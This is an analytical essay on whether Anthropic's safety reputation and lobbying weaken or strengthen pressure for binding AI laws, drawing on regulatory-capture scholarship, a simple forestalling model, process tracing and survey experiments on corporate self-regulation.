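# How a safety-branded AI company could weaken pressure for binding rules, and how to test it

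## The accusation, the three causal stories and who tells them

Anthropic is an American company that develops a family of artificial intelligence (AI) models called Claude and sells access to them. Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021 and presented it as the developer that would take the dangers of AI most seriously. In October 2026, the Semafor reporter Ashley Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, still described it as the frontier lab (a developer of the most capable models at a given time) with a long-standing reputation for promoting safety. This makes Anthropic the leading example of a safety-branded lab, an AI developer whose public identity rests on being more careful than its rivals.

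Anthropic asks governments to regulate it, but its critics say that it makes binding law on AI less likely, or weaker, by lowering the pressure for rules. Pressure here means what voters, advocates and officials do to obtain rules, including how many people support a law, how hard they campaign, which bills they introduce and how strict the text is. Defenders of the company think that it raises that pressure.

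### The seat at the table

Anthropic's founders argued that a group that wants to study the serious dangers of AI has to build large models itself. According to *Core views on AI safety* (2023), many of those dangers may appear only in systems near human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. If making advanced AI safe turned out to be impossible, Anthropic would also collect the evidence and warn the world so that its institutions could act. The founders conceded that such a company might speed up the development of the technology it was worried about.

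In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), adds a market mechanism he calls the "Race to the Top". A company adopts a responsible practice, good engineers join because of it, and rivals copy the practice to avoid losing recruits. Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He writes that the pull is stronger when the careful company leads the field, but that leading also speeds the field up. On balance, he expects Anthropic's existence to reduce the overall risk from AI.

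The argument about Washington is part of the same plan. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Shakeel Hashim (2026) writes that a big part of the company's stated theory of change is that leading on AI gets it into policy discussions, where it can argue for laws that match the scale of the risk. On this view, officials listen more closely to a company whose models they need to understand than to an advocacy group.

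Critics answer that a careful company does harm simply by taking part in policy discussions, because its presence gives officials a reason to believe that the industry can regulate itself and lets a firm that will be subject to the rules help write them.

### Promises and laws

A binding rule is a legal duty that a public authority or court can enforce against a company. Several American states now have such rules for AI developers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes recent state laws that require companies to set out and publish their safety practices. One of these laws, California's SB 53 from 2025, lets the state's attorney general seek penalties from a developer that violates it.

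A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no authority can enforce as law. Anthropic made one in September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy is a safety framework, a document in which a developer publishes how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It names capability thresholds at which Anthropic will tighten its safeguards. Anthropic set those thresholds and can change them. If it does, employees, customers and journalists may object, and their objections may hurt the company, but in 2023 no regulator could enforce the policy.

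A company policy and a statute can contain the same sentence about testing a model. They differ in who can change it and in what happens to a company that ignores it.

### From a careful company to weaker law

In one causal story, a safety-branded lab's reputation weakens the demand for binding rules. The lab publishes research on risks or holds a model back. For instance, Andrew Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Anthropic postponed the training of its next model from November 2026 to January to improve its security and the model's alignment. People form a good impression of the company, then come to think better of AI companies in general through a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing spreads to related things. Voters then worry less, advocates find fewer supporters, and legislators with crowded agendas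 turn to other issues. Any of these steps could fail. For example, a company that keeps telling the public that AI is dangerous may well frighten people into demanding laws.

The company could also weaken pressure for binding rules through its expertise, without influencing the public at all. Anthropic says that it has a "front-row seat" to the technology, as any frontier developer does and very few legislators do. Lawmakers have to learn from somebody what the newest models can do. The safety brand makes them discount the company's advice less than they would an ordinary industry lobbyist's, so its proposals become the draft from which everyone else works, and options it never proposed drop out of consideration. In October 2026, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that federal policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas in the form of a bill. The newsletter writer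 Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, worries that such a draft serves as a "template or anchor". Cimino's statement shows that the company had access to a small number of congressional offices, but not whether those offices would otherwise have written something stricter.

The last story is about voluntary promises. In the ceiling effect, a developer publishes a safety framework, others follow, and legislators later write into law only the standard that the industry has already accepted and will not fight. A harsher version is forestalling, in which officials treat the companies' promises as a substitute for a law and pass none. After six companies signed a safety pledge at the White House in September 2026, Joe Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety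 commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Juan Londono (2026) welcomed a path toward a self-regulatory standard. Neither article shows that the pledge stopped a law that was on its way.

A reader can accept one of these stories and reject the others. If no voter has heard of Anthropic, it can't have a halo effect on public opinion, but a congressional aide may still be working from the company's draft.

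### Who makes the charge

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, thinks Anthropic has fallen short since its first safety policy. She thinks the company focused on possible catastrophes and neglected harm from the chatbots people already use, such as everyday errors. She calls its caution a "veneer of safety" that it used for marketing and is now dropping because it no longer serves the company, which wants to show that it is "open for business". Her remarks are about marketing, so they bear on legislation only if the veneer reassured legislators as well as customers. If it did, and she is right that the company is dropping it, that reassurance should now be fading.

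Hashim, who edits the AI policy publication Transformer, makes a charge directly about law. He was responding to a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated and that leaked in October 2026. He wrote that political interest in AI safety was unusually high, and that the company's bill could slam this window for action shut, "forestalling stronger regulation in future". His reasoning depends on federal preemption, in which a US federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. If a weak federal law displaces the state laws on frontier AI and leaves no agency free to tighten the standards, only Congress can strengthen them, and it seldom acts. A company could therefore do lasting damage with a single bill, without lulling anybody. His prediction depends on something like that bill passing.

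In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, accepts that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but still thinks it a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulatory system. His example is Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators desks at AI companies and roughly the access that employees have. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and backs them with heavy fines. Without that backing, he argues, an evaluator is either paid by the industry's own funders or earns a fraction of what the people at the next desk earn, and will sooner or later apply for a job there. Karpf also points to a remedy missing from Amodei's plan. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has said that the commission could enforce existing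 rules far more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm. The omission is a small example of the expert-voice story, in which the company's proposals crowd out other people's.

Some writers in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI, trace the problem to the need for money. Building frontier models takes enormous sums, which investors and suppliers of computing power provide in the hope of a return. They can take their support elsewhere if a company forgoes too much profit. These writers therefore see the policy staff of a safety-branded lab as corporate lobbyists like any others, however sincere. They think legislators should start from scratch, because the company's safety framework lists only measures that companies find acceptable. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or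 a good part of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. Even if that is true, a company may give up revenue by choice and still oppose a law that takes the choice away.

Hashim suspects Anthropic of weakening rules to protect itself, but Tiana Lowe Doescher (2026), writing from the political right, makes the opposite complaint, that it wants rules for its own advantage. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher argues that the company needs regulation to keep the small group of leading AI firms in control of the market. Karpf comes close to combining the two complaints when he says that the company has called only for regulation that favours it over competitors.

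### Bad faith and bad effect

Much of this argument mixes two charges, one about the company's motives (bad faith) and one about the consequences of its actions (bad effect). The company's leaders act in bad faith if they ask for regulation in public while hoping to avoid it, or if they cultivate a reputation for safety in order to be left alone. The company has a bad effect if the law ends up weaker than it would have been without its influence. Judging the effect requires a counterfactual, which is an account of what would have happened without that influence.

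Karpf's argument requires only that a company's actions have a bad effect, whatever its motives. An executive who sincerely believes in a modest bill can crowd out a stronger one just as thoroughly as a cynic can. Conversely, a company that backs a strict law purely to burden its smaller rivals still adds to the support for that law. An embarrassing internal memo would therefore settle less than critics might hope, and a chief executive's sincerity does not answer the charge that matters most for policy.

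Amodei's defence mainly concerns motive. In early December 2026 he answered a critic on X, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report, reproduces the reply. He wrote that Anthropic had been pragmatic, seeking the strictest rules that could work in real political conditions, and that both opponents of regulation and some safety advocates had criticised it. He admitted mistakes over the leaked draft and denied that the company had given up on tougher law. All of that could be true, and Anthropic's pragmatism could still have kept supporters of stricter rules from passing a bill they might otherwise have won.

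### The case that such a company helps

If every frontier developer opposed a bill, legislators would hear from everyone who builds these systems that compliance was impossible or ruinous, and hardly anyone in the room could tell whether that was true. One developer's support breaks that unanimity. Anton Leicht, in *Anthropic Against Itself*, calls this "industry cover". Anthropic usually stands between the safety organisations and the rest of the industry, so politicians can use its position to judge how objectionable a proposal is. They reason privately that if Anthropic can live with a bill, it cannot be that toxic. Leicht notes that Anthropic was the only major company not to reject SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, outright. Presumably the effect also works in reverse, and a bill looks extreme when the most safety-minded company asks for it to be softened.

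Voluntary practice can help in the same way, by showing that rules are workable. If a company already tests its models for dangerous abilities and publishes the results, its competitors will find it hard to claim that this can't be done. In its response to a draft report from an AI working group set up by California's governor, Anthropic said that many of the recommendations matched its existing practices. A believer in the ceiling effect will read that as a sign that the recommendations ask for little that is new, while a defender will read it as a sign that companies can comply. The overlap fits both readings, which differ only on whether, without the practice, California would have had a stricter rule or no rule.

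The company's public position also does not look much like a plea for self-regulation. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Nileena Sunil, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the company urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a rigorous federal law on catastrophic risks. Stanton writes that Amodei said in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because a single company's defection could put the public at risk. He called for mandatory testing and for the government to be able to block both a model's release and its use inside the company, subject to a defined administrative process. That goes well beyond publishing a safety framework. If lawmakers did what he asked, the voluntary commitments would have served as a floor.

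If Anthropic stopped advising lawmakers, the effect would also depend on who replaced it. Lawmakers would still need somebody to explain frontier AI to them, and the remaining developers have staked less of their reputation on caution. Critics would prefer academics, civil servants and independent researchers, but that is a good alternative only to the extent that they have inside access to the newest models.

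Leicht himself doubts that the company's support has made much difference. Its attempt at a compromise on SB 1047 failed, and he suspects that SB 53 would have passed without its support. If he is right, the accusation is weaker too, since a company with too little influence to get a bill passed may also be unable to block one.

### Laws, bills and pledges, 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: Seven AI companies, Anthropic among them, make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
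- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.
- August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI.
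- 2 June 2026: President Donald Trump issues an executive order with a voluntary 30-day review mechanism, according to Digital Applied (2026).
- July 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would require outside evaluation of AI companies.
- August 2026: AI companies meet officials at the White House about rules for frontier models, as Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports.
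- 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign the voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.
- 16 October 2026: *Politico* publishes Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315.
- 20 October 2026: Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company will revise the draft.
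- 30 November 2026: Amodei proposes five principles for legislation and announces a voluntary 14-day wait before each new model may work on improving its successors.
- Early December 2026: Amodei promises that Anthropic will support state and federal bills in line with those principles, with federal rules mainly as a minimum, 凤凰网 reports.

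## Turning the accusation into claims that could be false

Amodei has promised to support state and federal bills, but a determined critic can treat whatever Anthropic does about a bill as evidence for the accusation. If Anthropic supports the bill, the critic can conclude that it is weak, because companies seldom ask for rules that hurt them. If Anthropic opposes the bill, the critic can say the company is fighting regulation. If Anthropic says nothing, the critic can say it is withholding an endorsement that might have helped the bill pass. The company's defenders can likewise explain each response in its favor. They can call support leadership, describe opposition as an effort to save a workable law from careless drafting, and say that silence is tactful because an AI company's endorsement could discredit a bill.

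Both sides have already made arguments that could be turned into testable claims. Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, the White House "AI czar", accused Anthropic of regulatory capture through "fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy". Nolan (2025), *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Amodei rejected the charge. A year later Hashim interpreted the company's draft federal bill as an attempt to protect itself from rules. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic also disagrees with other big technology firms over a Massachusetts proposal, which would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. A defender will count this split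 as help for regulation. Sacks could count it as more capture, and Karpf could see the proposal as another rule that favours Anthropic over its competitors. The split can't show who is right unless each of them said in advance what he expected to see.

In *Science*, a lecture on what separates science from pseudoscience, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) recalled describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. The case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, but Adler immediately used the theory to explain it, without having seen the child. The theory could equally well explain a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one. Adler's admirers took this as a strength, but Popper came to see it as a weakness, because a theory that fits every possible event rules nothing out. He proposed agreeing beforehand on which observations would refute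 a theory. He still thought untestable ideas could have value, since Adler might well have seen something true and many scientific theories began as myths that somebody later made precise.

Scholars of regulatory capture, the bending of regulation toward the interests of the industry it governs, have long had the same trouble. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission supervising the railroads satisfied the "popular clamor" for oversight, while the oversight was almost entirely nominal. Later writers repeatedly cited the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that it shows only what one interested observer expected the commission to do.

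A law that suits an industry is also weak evidence that the industry influenced it. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter describe the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Many accounts attributed the decision to the quiet influence of existing stations that wanted to keep competitors out. A closer look at the record turned up essentially no evidence of this, and every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision. Similarly, a clause that Anthropic likes may be in a bill because every major interest group supports it.

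Carpenter and Moss therefore ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things: give an account of the public interest that others can dispute, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. A critic who alleges only a bad effect doesn't need to show intent but still has to do the rest, which requires a baseline for measuring the shift.

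### Choosing the counterfactual

Hashim compares existing texts in calling Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act and, in one respect, arguably weaker than current law. Nobody has written the counterfactual text, and "without the company's influence" can mean at least three things.

The first comparison is with a world in which nobody founded Anthropic. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI or started a charity, Claude would not exist, and rivals would have had no Anthropic safety framework to copy in 2023. This is the right comparison for somebody deciding whether to found, fund or join a safety-branded lab, but it is nearly impossible to carry out because so much changes at once. For example, the technology might have advanced more slowly, and then fewer people would have wanted a law in 2026.

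A narrower comparison is with the same company, with the same models, money and lobbyists, but without the safety brand, so that voters and officials see it as one more large AI developer. This isolates the effect of reputation, which is the mechanism in the halo story and part of the mechanism in the expert-voice story. Researchers can approximate the comparison in survey experiments by describing the same company to different people and mentioning its caution to only some of them. The result would help a legislator decide how far to trust advice from a company with a good reputation.

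The remaining possibility is that Anthropic keeps its brand but stays out of policy, circulating no draft bills, endorsing nothing and sending nobody to testify. Critics of the company's policy work need this comparison, and it is the one Anthropic's managers could put into practice immediately.

The October draft shows how much the three can differ. If Anthropic had stayed out of policy, congressional offices would not have had the draft. If it had lacked the brand, they would have received the same draft from a company they trusted less, and safety advocates might have been less shocked by it. If it had never existed, even the FRONTIER Act might look different or not exist. The effects could also work in opposite directions, since a reputation for caution could make voters less worried while the company's lobbying saves bills. Proving that the reputation reassures voters would therefore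 not show that Anthropic should stop lobbying.

### Choosing the outcome

Pressure for binding rules could mean public support, advocates' effort, the text of bills or enactment, and a company can affect one of these without affecting the others. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018), a study of voluntary environmental programmes, therefore tested voters, activists and government officials separately.

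In October 2026, two of these measures may have moved in opposite directions. Anthropic's draft bill asked for less than the FRONTIER Act on several points, so a researcher looking only at proposed text would record a push toward weaker law. But after the draft leaked, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry", and within days Anthropic had promised revisions. A researcher measuring advocates' effort might have recorded an increase, though Anthropic probably didn't intend one.

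One bill can be stronger than another in some provisions and weaker in others. Hashim, a critic of the draft, thinks it improves on the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. He finds it much worse on the standards for outside evaluators and the government's power to block a model. Whether the draft is "weaker" overall depends on how much weight each provision gets, and the scorer should fix those weights before learning who wrote which text.

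Enactment matters most, but it is a poor measure of one company's influence because only a few states have passed laws on frontier AI and each law had many causes. SB 1047, a strict bill that Newsom vetoed, scores high on text and zero on enactment. Three counterfactuals and four outcomes make twelve versions of the accusation, and someone who picks among them after seeing the evidence will probably find one that fits.

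### The economics of forestalling

Economists who study forestalling have found that whether less pressure is worse for the public depends on what the public gets in exchange, though critics usually assume that it is worse. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), consumers have to bear a cost to enter politics, and firms can keep them out by voluntarily restraining themselves until a political fight is no longer worth that cost. The paper also examines releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and finds that a greater threat led firms to release less. That supports one half of the theory, that firms behave better when they fear a law, but it doesn't show whether the better behaviour then prevented a law.

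A stripped-down version of the argument takes four quantities. Let B be what a law is worth to its advocates, v what the companies' voluntary restraint is worth to them, p the chance that a campaign succeeds and C the cost of campaigning. Advocates who stay at home get v. Advocates who campaign get B if they win and keep v if they lose, and they pay C either way, which comes to pB + (1 − p)v − C on average. Subtracting v gives the condition under which a campaign is worthwhile:

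p(B − v) > C

Suppose, purely for illustration, that B is 100, p is 0.3 and C is 20. If the companies do nothing, v is 0 and a campaign is worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10. If they adopt restraint worth 40, the campaign's expected benefit falls to 0.3 × 60 = 18, which is less than its cost of 20, so rational advocates stop. Any restraint worth more than B − C/p, about 33, would have the same effect, so the companies can prevent the law by delivering about a third of its value.

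In this example, the loss of pressure harmed nobody. The advocates now have 40 for certain, whereas a campaign against companies that did nothing would have brought them 10 on average. A critic who saw only that campaigning had stopped would have wrongly counted this as a defeat for the advocates.

The result changes if the restraint does not last. Suppose the companies keep their promise with probability 0.2 and a broken promise is worth nothing. The restraint is then worth 0.2 × 40 = 8, less than the 10 the advocates could have expected with no promise. But advocates who knew this would have kept campaigning. A law would improve on the promise by 92, so a campaign would have an expected benefit of 0.3 × 92 = 27.6 and a cost of 20. The harm therefore comes from a mistake about how long the promise will last, or from a lost opportunity. Advocates who find out in time can campaign later, unless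 the public has lost interest by then or a federal law has blocked state laws. This is why Hashim's worry about a closing policy window is so important to the argument.

Researchers can check how long promises last. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies on how well their public actions match the commitments that the White House secured in 2023. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025 in ways that outside observers thought weakened several commitments. One revision is not enough to estimate the probability that a promise will be weakened, and a revised promise may keep much of its value. But because companies can revise their safety frameworks, advocates should not value them as if they were permanent.

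The same inequality can represent all three causal stories and their opposite. A halo effect lowers p, because fewer voters will back a campaign, and it may lead people to credit careless companies with restraint that only one company has shown. An expert whose draft becomes the template lowers B, the value of the law on offer. The ceiling effect pulls B down toward v, and when the two are equal, a campaign has nothing to gain. A company that supports a bill raises p. With restraint worth 40, any p above one third makes the campaign worthwhile again, and a p of 0.5 makes it worth 10. If the company gives its support in exchange for a softer bill, worth 80 instead of 100, the gain disappears, since 0.5 × 40 − 20 = 0. A company can endorse a bill and weaken it in the same deal, so a fair test has to measure both.

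The model also predicts when companies will make promises. Baron's *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics* models a firm that restrains itself to forestall an activist's campaign, and restrains itself less when campaigning costs more. In the illustrative case, raising the cost of campaigning, C, from 20 to 24 cuts the restraint needed from about 33 to 20, and at a C of 30 the companies need not offer anything. If AI companies make promises to head off laws, their promises should grow when advocates are well funded and the public is alarmed, and shrink when the threat recedes. A company that maintains costly restraint when no law is threatened is probably acting for some other reason.

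*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) adds a regulator to the contest between firms and activists. Without an active regulator, firms restrain themselves to avoid or end a boycott, and activists gain from being able to pressure them. When a regulator is active, firms restrain themselves to head off public rules, and activists end up worse off. On this reasoning, a safety framework could displace little regulation in a country where no law was in reach, but much more in the autumn of 2026, with the FRONTIER Act before Congress and several states legislating.

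Egorov and Harstad also observed, four years before Anthropic existed, that self-regulation is more common in the United States and public regulation more common in Europe. A critic who contrasts the European Union's AI Act with the White House pledges is therefore describing an old difference and can't attribute it to one company.

### What each story predicts

Timing matters because the lack of a law can lead to a voluntary agreement, rather than result from it. Lyon (2000) argues in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that governments may turn to voluntary agreements as weak tools when political opposition has already made a tax infeasible. The agreement would then not be the reason there is no law. The White House pledge of September 2026 could be an example. To tell whether a pledge forestalled a bill or followed one that was already failing, a researcher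 has to know how likely the bill was to pass before the pledge.

| Story | What it predicts | What the opposite story predicts | What tells them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halo effect | People who learn about one careful lab think better of other AI companies and want a law less | People who hear an AI company warn about AI take the danger more seriously and want a law more | Support for a law among people who read about the lab's caution, compared with similar people who did not |
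| Expert voice | After contact with the company, drafts move toward its proposals and lose stricter options | The company's information lets staff write duties that they would otherwise have left out | Dated drafts from before and after each contact, with every change scored as stricter or looser |
| Ceiling effect | Sponsors start with more than companies already do and cut back to existing practice | Sponsors start from existing practice and add duties that no company has accepted | The first drafts, and any duty in the final law that goes beyond every company's practice |
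| Forestalling | A bill with good prospects stalls after a pledge, and officials give the pledge as the reason | The bill advances, and its sponsors cite the pledge as proof that companies can comply | The bill's support before the pledge, and what undecided legislators did afterwards |

The ceiling effect shows why the last column is needed. The overlap between Anthropic's practice and the recommendations of California's working group is consistent with either explanation, and only early drafts could show whether the drafters had first wanted to recommend more.

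Malhotra and colleagues found in experiments that modest voluntary programmes reduced demand for strict environmental rules, most strongly when every company in an industry took part. If AI is similar, an industry-wide pledge should weaken pressure for binding rules more than one lab's good conduct does. Evidence that Anthropic's caution alone lowers support for such rules as much as a joint pledge would therefore be surprising, and would support the accusation more strongly for that reason. If only joint pledges lowered support, the accusation would be weaker, because critics would also have to argue that Anthropic led the other companies to join.

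### Process tracing

Experiments and counts of bills reveal little about why one particular bill changed, so political scientists use process tracing for that question. They break a causal claim about a single case into steps and check whether each step left the evidence it should have. Mahoney describes two main kinds of test. A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if the claim is true, so failing it rules out the claim, but passing it doesn't prove the claim. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very unlikely to exist unless the claim were true. Finding that evidence nearly proves the claim, but not finding it weakens the claim only slightly.

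If a later version of the FRONTIER Act let outside evaluators certify themselves, as Anthropic's draft does, a critic might blame the draft. A hoop test would be whether the staff who changed the text had seen the draft or heard what was in it beforehand. Anthropic shared the draft with only a few congressional offices, so this test would be hard to pass for a change made before the leak on 16 October. Passing would mean much less for a later change, because anyone could have read the draft by then. A smoking gun would be a dated message in which a staff member deletes the old requirement and cites Anthropic's draft as the reason.

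Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts out thinking the critic's claim 30 per cent likely. If the staff would have seen the draft in 95 per cent of cases where the claim is true and in half of the cases where it is false, learning that they saw it raises the probability to about 45 per cent, and learning that they did not lowers it to about 4 per cent. Now suppose that the incriminating message would exist and come to light in 20 per cent of cases where the claim is true and in 1 per cent where it is false. Finding it raises the probability from 30 per cent to about 90 per cent, but searching without success lowers it only to about 26 per cent. Staff seldom write such things down, so an unsuccessful search would do little to clear the company.

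Several explanations can also be true at once. The White House, other AI companies and Anthropic might all have pushed to delete the same clause, and evidence that one of them did would not show that another did. The critic would still have to show that the clause would have survived without Anthropic's involvement, which again depends on the choice of counterfactual.

A hoop test can already be applied to the claim that Anthropic's bill weakened the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the Act in July 2026, based on a discussion draft that appeared in June. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's bill was circulated as late as September. If no office saw the bill before the summer, it can't explain any weakness in the Act as introduced. However, Cimino says Anthropic had been promoting the ideas behind its bill for months, so the claim that those ideas softened the Act would have to be tested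 against separate dates.

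## Testing whether one careful company makes the whole industry look safer

A halo effect among voters would consist of many people each worrying a little less about AI. It would leave no drafts or messages as evidence, so researchers have to compare people who know about a careful company with similar people who don't. The critics' argument requires two things to be true. Knowing about the company's caution must lower the risk that people see in the AI industry as a whole, and people who see less risk must want a law less. If either is false, a reputation for safety may attract customers without reducing support for any bill.

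One careful company could instead make its rivals look worse, which is called a contrast effect. A voter who reads that Anthropic delayed a training run to improve its security may wonder whether other developers would do the same, and may want a law that requires them to.

Which reaction dominates depends partly on how people judge an industry. Suppose, for illustration, that they average over its companies, giving the careful one a quarter of the weight, and that news of its caution lowers its perceived risk by 0.4 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average, which lets researchers compare surveys with different scales.) If opinions of the other companies stay the same, the industry's perceived risk falls by 0.1 standard deviations. But if the news raises the perceived risk of the others by more than about 0.13 standard deviations,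 the industry looks more dangerous than before.

Some voters may judge the industry by its worst company instead of its average one. That is sensible if one careless developer could release a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon. For these voters, a careful company makes the industry look safer only if it improves their opinion of its rivals. Pollution is different because a factory that cuts its own emissions reduces the harm whatever its neighbours do. Most of the experiments on voluntary action concern environmental problems, so they may overstate how much one careful company would reassure people about AI.

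### Experiments on voluntary action by companies

Malhotra and colleagues ran experiments on modest voluntary programmes across six environmental issues, including a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink. Demand for strict rules fell among voters, government officials and even activists, whom the researchers reached through the bird-conservation group Audubon. The results for officials and activists are the most worrying for anyone who fears a halo effect, because these groups do most of the work of getting a rule passed, and one might expect them not to be swayed by a modest promise.

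In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill tested single companies, so their work is closer to the case of Anthropic. (ESG refers to companies' environmental, social and governance efforts.) They ran two experiments with more than 2,800 people, in samples meant to represent the US population. One compared participants who read about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste with participants who didn't. Participants also learned that the company supported a bottle-deposit bill, that it opposed the bill, or nothing about its position. The pledges improved people's opinion of Coca-Cola's morality and credibility, but had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill and didn't make the company's advice on it noticeably more persuasive.

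Kim and colleagues designed the other experiment to make opinion as easy to move as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm views on them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect there. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to limit these insecticides, with an endorsement from the campaign group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points on a 100-point scale (a seventh of a standard deviation) when the researchers compared different people, and by about 5 points when they compared each person's own answers. Those who had read about Walmart thought the company less likely to oppose regulation, a belief associated with more support. They also thought that somebody was already fixing the problem, which was associated with less support and is the only one of the two beliefs that the halo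 story includes.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the comparison in which a whole industry takes part and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the description, support fell by less than 2 points out of 100, a drop that was only marginally significant. That is less than a tenth of a standard deviation if answers varied as much as in the Walmart comparison.

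Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, also found that corporate announcements can raise support for legislation, though the effect varied with participants' politics. Their two studies, on practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, asked whether an announcement makes people think the private sector has the problem under control or alerts them to a problem that needs a law. Reviewing earlier research, Kim and colleagues describe the increase in support that followed individual firms' commitments as moderate, and as particularly clear among conservatives.

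Experiments in Switzerland give the critics more support. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2020) surveyed 1,564 people about rules for Swiss companies operating abroad. About 60 per cent initially favoured state intervention. Self-regulation by companies lowered that share, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

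In November 2018, Bernauer's team asked more than 3,000 Swiss citizens about a ballot proposal to make companies liable in Swiss courts for damage they cause abroad. *What does the public think about corporate responsibility?* (Meyer, 2019) reports that 60 per cent said they would vote for it. In a hypothetical scenario where companies took strong voluntary measures, the predicted yes vote was between 50 and 55 per cent. If support follows a bell curve, this drop is a shift of roughly 0.13 to 0.25 standard deviations. Survey researchers would call this a small effect, but it could decide a close referendum.

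Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested how people respond when companies are accused of greenwashing, or exaggerating how green they are. The study asked 2,112 Swiss adults about either plastic waste from supermarkets or emissions from imported cars. About a third first read a neutral text on parliamentary procedure, and another third read about the industry's voluntary efforts. The rest read about the same efforts and then an imitation magazine article that accused the companies of greenwashing. Compared with the neutral text, the accusation lowered people's belief in the effectiveness of voluntary measures by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale (0.41 standard deviations). It also strengthened their belief that protecting the environment was against the companies' economic interest, by 0.24 standard deviations. Support for mandatory reporting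 and for strict legislation hardly changed, and neither differed significantly from the neutral group.

This suggests that the link between beliefs about companies and demand for law is weak, but it doesn't prove that there is none. With about 700 people in each group, the experiment would often have missed an effect smaller than 0.15 standard deviations. Support for restricting disposable products was also already high, so it had little room to rise. And in the plastics case, the accusation made people put more responsibility on consumers. If AI users react the same way to a broken promise, they may cancel a subscription instead of writing to a legislator.

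### Why the results conflict

The experiments that most clearly reduced support for regulation involved either a whole industry or measures that participants had reason to believe in. NRP 73's *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives*, which summarizes the Swiss project's findings, likewise reports that voluntary measures can lower support for regulation if companies commit to external audits and keep up their cooperation across sectors. Kim and colleagues studied one company at a time and found no effect or a small increase in support.

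On this evidence, a single safety-branded lab's caution should do little by itself to reduce support for a law, because its rivals are free to do less. A joint pledge such as the one of September 2026 is more likely to reduce support. One careful company could still have a similar effect if people assume that its practices are normal in the industry. For example, a reader who sees a headline about safety testing at Anthropic may remember only that "AI companies" test their models. Researchers can check for this by asking participants how many of the leading developers they think follow the practice.

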